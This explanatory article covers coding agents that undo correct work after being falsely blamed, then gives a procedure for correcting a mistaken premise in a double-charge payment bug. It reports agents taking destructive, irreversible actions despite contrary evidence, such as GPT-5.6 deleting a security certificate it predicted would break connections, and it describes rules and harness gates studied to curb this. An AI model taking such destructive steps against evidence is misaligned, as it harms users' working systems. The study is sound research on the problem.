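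Across 14 models in Claude Code, the share of runs in which agents damaged the correct work ranged from 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.06% (MiniMax-M2.7). It was 19.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.2% for GPT-5.6. The researchers replayed fixed events, such as connections to a website, on the final state and counted any failure as damage.

In one task, a team leader blamed a website's security certificate for a mismatch. GPT-5.6 found no replacement certificate and predicted that removing the existing one would disable secure connections to the site. It removed the certificate anyway, and those connections stopped working.

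Stronger models often damaged the existing work after finding evidence in its favour. Claude Opus 5 had found and cited this evidence in more than half of the runs in which it did damage. Weaker models were more likely to accept the blame without using the evidence and then carry out the "fix".

Work that the agent had just finished and verified fared no better overall than work it had inherited. Agents used the supporting evidence less when they had just done the work, although the average damage was about one point lower. The two groups contained different tasks, so small differences between them are weak evidence.

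These results are consistent with the evidence that agents rarely question their own work, because in both cases the agent accepts what is in its context instead of checking. It builds on work that the context presents as done until somebody objects, then changes the work to match the latest message. Kumaran and colleagues found the same combination in a simpler setting, where a model held on to an answer it could see but gave too much weight to advice against it. Reluctance and overcorrection can therefore occur in the same agent, and neither is a good sign of whether the work is right.

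The shop's user could easily trigger the second failure. If double charges continued after turn 5, the user might write, "The queue is duplicating notifications. Get rid of it." Removing the queue, one of the few sound changes in the session, would make double charges more common again.

Mao and colleagues told agents not to undo verified work unless the project contained new evidence that they could check. In tests with GPT-5.6 and MiniMax-M3, this rule reduced the share of runs with damage from 41.9% to 13.2%. A gate in the harness, which blocked irreversible actions when the agent seemed to be giving in or overlooking evidence, brought the share down to 10.8%.

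However, all of the accusations in the benchmark were false, so an agent can score well by never changing anything, and the benchmark doesn't show how often these safeguards would also block a justified correction. The rule is still sensible for the user to follow, because it requires evidence, such as a log line, rather than a confident assertion.

### What to delete, carry over and state

The user's first step is to check the correction as carefully as the original diagnosis. In the shop example, that means looking at more than one double charge, since some may have another cause. The next step depends on where the premise is kept. The steps in the table are cumulative, so a premise that has reached the notes usually requires all four.

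| Where the premise is kept | What to delete | What to carry over | What fact to state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation and any summary of it | The whole session, by starting a fresh conversation | The symptom, the user's requirements and the raw log lines | "Event 4417 arrived at 14:02 and again at 14:31, with a charge after each" |
| The code | The payment lock, unless something else needs it, and the two-second refund rule | The queue and all unrelated work | "The provider can send one notification several times, so the handler must ignore event numbers it has already processed" |
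| The tests | The two-thread test, unless the lock stays for another reason | Tests of other behaviour | "The same event delivered twice, half an hour apart, must produce one charge" |
| The notes | The rule that all payment writes must hold the lock, and any claim that it stopped the double charges | Notes that somebody has checked | "Double charges came from repeated notifications; see event 4417 in the log" |

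Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole. The evidence for its parts comes from chats, benchmarks with hidden tests and one company's internal tool.

If the user catches the mistake at turn 1, before the agent has edited anything, only the first row applies. One message with the log lines may be enough, and rewinding to before the diagnosis is an easy alternative. If the agent has added the lock but nothing else depends on it, the user can restore the previous version of the code. By turn 6, restoring that version would also remove the queue, which should stay.

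When several rows apply, the user should correct the notes first, because a new conversation loads them before the user types anything. Replacing the false rule is better than adding a correction below it, which would leave the agent with two contradictory instructions. A note that loads in every session also serves as a repeated reminder, and in Serval's ledger experiment repeated reminders were far more reliable than a single one.

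The first message of the fresh conversation could read, "Some customers have paid twice for one order. Event 4417 arrived at 14:02 and again at 14:31, and the handler charged the card both times. We blamed a race condition and added a payment lock, which I now think was a mistake. Before you edit anything, check these entries in the log. Then list everything that uses the lock and any other reason to keep it."

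The message includes the old theory because the agent will find the lock anyway and could mistake it for an established design. It includes a request to check the log because the new diagnosis could be wrong too. The request for a list before any edits is there to keep the agent from responding to the criticism by removing the queue along with the lock.

Once the new test passes, somebody must recheck the past charges, this time matching them by event number, and repay the customers that the refund module missed.
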